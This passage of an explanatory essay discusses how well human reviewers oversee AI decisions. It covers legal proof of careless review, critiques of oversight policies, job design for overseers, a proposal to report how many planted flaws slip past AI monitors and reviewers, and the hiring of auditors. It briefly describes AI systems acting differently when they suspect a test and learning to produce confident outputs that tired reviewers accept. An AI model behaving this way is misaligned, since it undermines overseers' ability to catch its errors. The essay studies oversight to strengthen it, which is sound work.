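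Somebody would still have to prove that it had occurred. One missed error is rarely enough proof, since even careful reviewers miss some. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on decisions. An average of 1.2 seconds per denial, as reported at Cigna, would be hard to defend, while an average of 72 seconds would be more debatable.

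For some decisions, people also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised minimum. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so the employer might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, could lead to a third answer.

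Planted errors avoid both difficulties when the mistake is clear-cut, such as a wrong date, because the employer knows the right answer and can collect dozens of results. Planted errors are much less useful for testing judgments of fairness, because the people planting them would first have to agree on what counts as unfair.

Without a legal duty to test its reviewers, however, an employer may have a reason not to, because the results could help someone suing it. If an insurer's tests show that its reviewers miss 60% of planted errors, a patient's lawyer could ask for those records, which would not exist if the insurer had never tested. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every deployer to test its reviewers, or by treating employers more leniently when they find and correct problems, much as aviation regulators treat pilots who report their own mistakes.

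EU data protection law may give employers another reason to want reviewers to really check automated decisions. With some exceptions, it prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's final decision had depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions in this sense. The exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law would protect some insurers, but a company that relied on its reviewers' signatures alone would be taking a risk.

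### Green's objection to human oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people could not do so reliably. Under such a policy, a government agency can adopt a flawed system and reassure the public that a person has the final say. If the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

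Britain's exam results in 2020 illustrate how little effect outside review can have. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues call the general danger an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

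Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it was appropriate and provide evidence that any planned human oversight worked. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which could not use the system unless it showed that its overseers caught errors. Article 14 instead requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee.

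Test results give good reason to demand this evidence. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while airport screeners found hidden items in 79% of covert tests. The tasks were very different, but the results are far enough apart that no agency should assume its own staff will do well.

Evidence collected before deployment can go out of date, though. Reviewers in a six-week trial may know that their results will decide whether the agency can use the system. A year later, they may be tired of the work, and the AI may make a tenth as many errors. An approval would be more reliable if it expired or required the agency to keep planting errors to test the reviewers.

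Waiting for proof can also cause harm. If a benefits office's staff wrongly refuse one claim in 10 and a new system would wrongly refuse one in 50, delaying the system by a year would leave more people without money they are owed than using it with poor oversight. Green's proposal could allow for this, because an agency could argue that the system was safe enough without relying on human overseers.

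### Designing jobs in which people can oversee

Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's scepticism about simply adding a person to a process. But they argue that developers and employers can create conditions in which overseers do better, and they list ways to do so.

Several of these measures change the overseer's job. The employer would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as targets for volume of output, and separate roles so that nobody checks work whose approval benefits them. A claims department could do this by ensuring that no reviewer's manager has a bonus tied to the number of claims closed. Separating roles is harder with coding agents, because the developer who approves each step usually also wants the job finished. A company could ask a colleague to approve the riskiest steps, but the developer would then have to wait.

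Rotation is meant to prevent fatigue and loss of skill. People can move between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. If the claims reviewer decided some claims without seeing the AI's draft, she would practise the judgement she needs to correct its drafts. Her employer would also learn how accurate she is on her own, which it needs to know before deciding when she should trust the AI.

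Other measures make people think before they approve. Overseers might record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a software company that added such steps could lose customers.

The inventory also includes planted errors. If an overseer misses one, the employer can respond with a break, rotation or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues note that planted errors, breaks, rotation, separate roles and audits do not depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment. A tired reviewer may type a meaningless answer to an on-screen question, but a scheduled break starts even if she doesn't notice that she needs one.

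Employers could also look for warning signs in ordinary work. A reviewer may spend less time on each file while approving the same share, disagree with the machine less often as a shift goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. All of these have innocent explanations, such as a machine that has improved or a reviewer who has learned the job.

These measures are also easy to fake. Mitchell and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are judged by it. If the insurer rewarded longer reviews, the reviewer could leave a file open while she did something else. If it counted requests for information, she could open the medical notes without reading them. A score based on catching planted errors is harder to fake, as long as it also counts false alarms.

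Collecting all this data is also surveillance, and the results could end up in performance ratings. Mitchell and colleagues say these trade-offs need more work. As a partial answer, an outside body could hold individual scores and give managers only the department's results, but managers would then have to rely on that body to arrange retraining for particular people.

Careless approvals can also affect the AI system, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If developers count every approval as a success, a system may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept, and so become harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. For example, a developer could give less weight to approvals from sessions in which the user missed a planted error.

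### Reporting how many planted flaws get through

Mitchell and colleagues leave it to developers and employers to adopt these measures. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues of Apollo Research proposed that AI companies tell governments how well their oversight performs. Each company would plant known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way to break in, throughout its AI agents' work. It would then report the share that neither its AI monitors nor its human reviewers caught. The proposal has precedents in airports and clinical laboratories.

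Because the planted flaws could appear anywhere, the total would include activity that no monitor reads. But a regulator would need more than the total to know what to fix.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that reached human reviewers | 900 | 500 |
| Flaws that reviewers recognised | 450 | 450 |
| Overall miss rate | 55% | 55% |
| Reviewers' own miss rate | 50% | 10% |

Company A needs to find out why its reviewers dismiss half the real problems they see. Company B's reviewers are doing well, and it should improve its monitors.

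Measuring the reviewers separately would take time at a company where people read only about 50 cases a week. If five of those were planted as tests, a tenth of the reviewers' work, the company would have 50 results after ten weeks. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small decline.

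Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these tests would probably make detection look better than it is, since people and AI systems may behave differently when they suspect a test. A company that chose which flaws to plant could choose easy ones, so reports from different companies would be comparable only if someone else set the difficulty. The company would still need a secure record of every flaw so that it could remove a planted security hole before anyone used the code.

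The proposal includes a similar test for senior staff. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and report how often those people rejected deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. This would be harder to measure, because a company that made only 20 such decisions a year could not plant enough bad proposals to calculate a useful rate without wasting a lot of its leaders' time. If leaders approved a flawed proposal, that could still prompt a useful conversation about what they had read beforehand.

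Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to set up a task force that would develop the reporting rules. Companies could report confidentially to the government, publish the figures in legally required safety reports, or both. Outside assessors or government staff would examine the reports. Apollo Research already tests monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain work from such a rule, but this does not weaken the argument that nobody outside these companies knows how well their reviewers perform.

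### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The outside audits are delegated monitoring, since an auditor can look inside a company on behalf of customers and the public, who cannot.

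The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

The companies are to hire the auditors, so they will presumably also choose and pay them. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment there, and those auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. AI auditors may be more honest, but they have so few possible clients that they have a strong reason not to offend any of them. An auditor that worked for two of the six companies would lose half its clients for this work if one left.

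A common fund could pay the auditors, and a government body could assign them at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would help less if only two or three firms had the expertise, because a company would soon get the same auditor again. The common fund would still prevent any single company from withholding an auditor's fee.

An independent auditor also needs access to the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues describe an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, as the most extensive so far. Even in that assessment, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

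Somebody would have to test the auditors too. A government inspector could plant a failure in a company's monitoring records and see whether the auditor reported it. The inspector would need direct access to those records, because a company that helped plant the failure could tell the auditor where to look.
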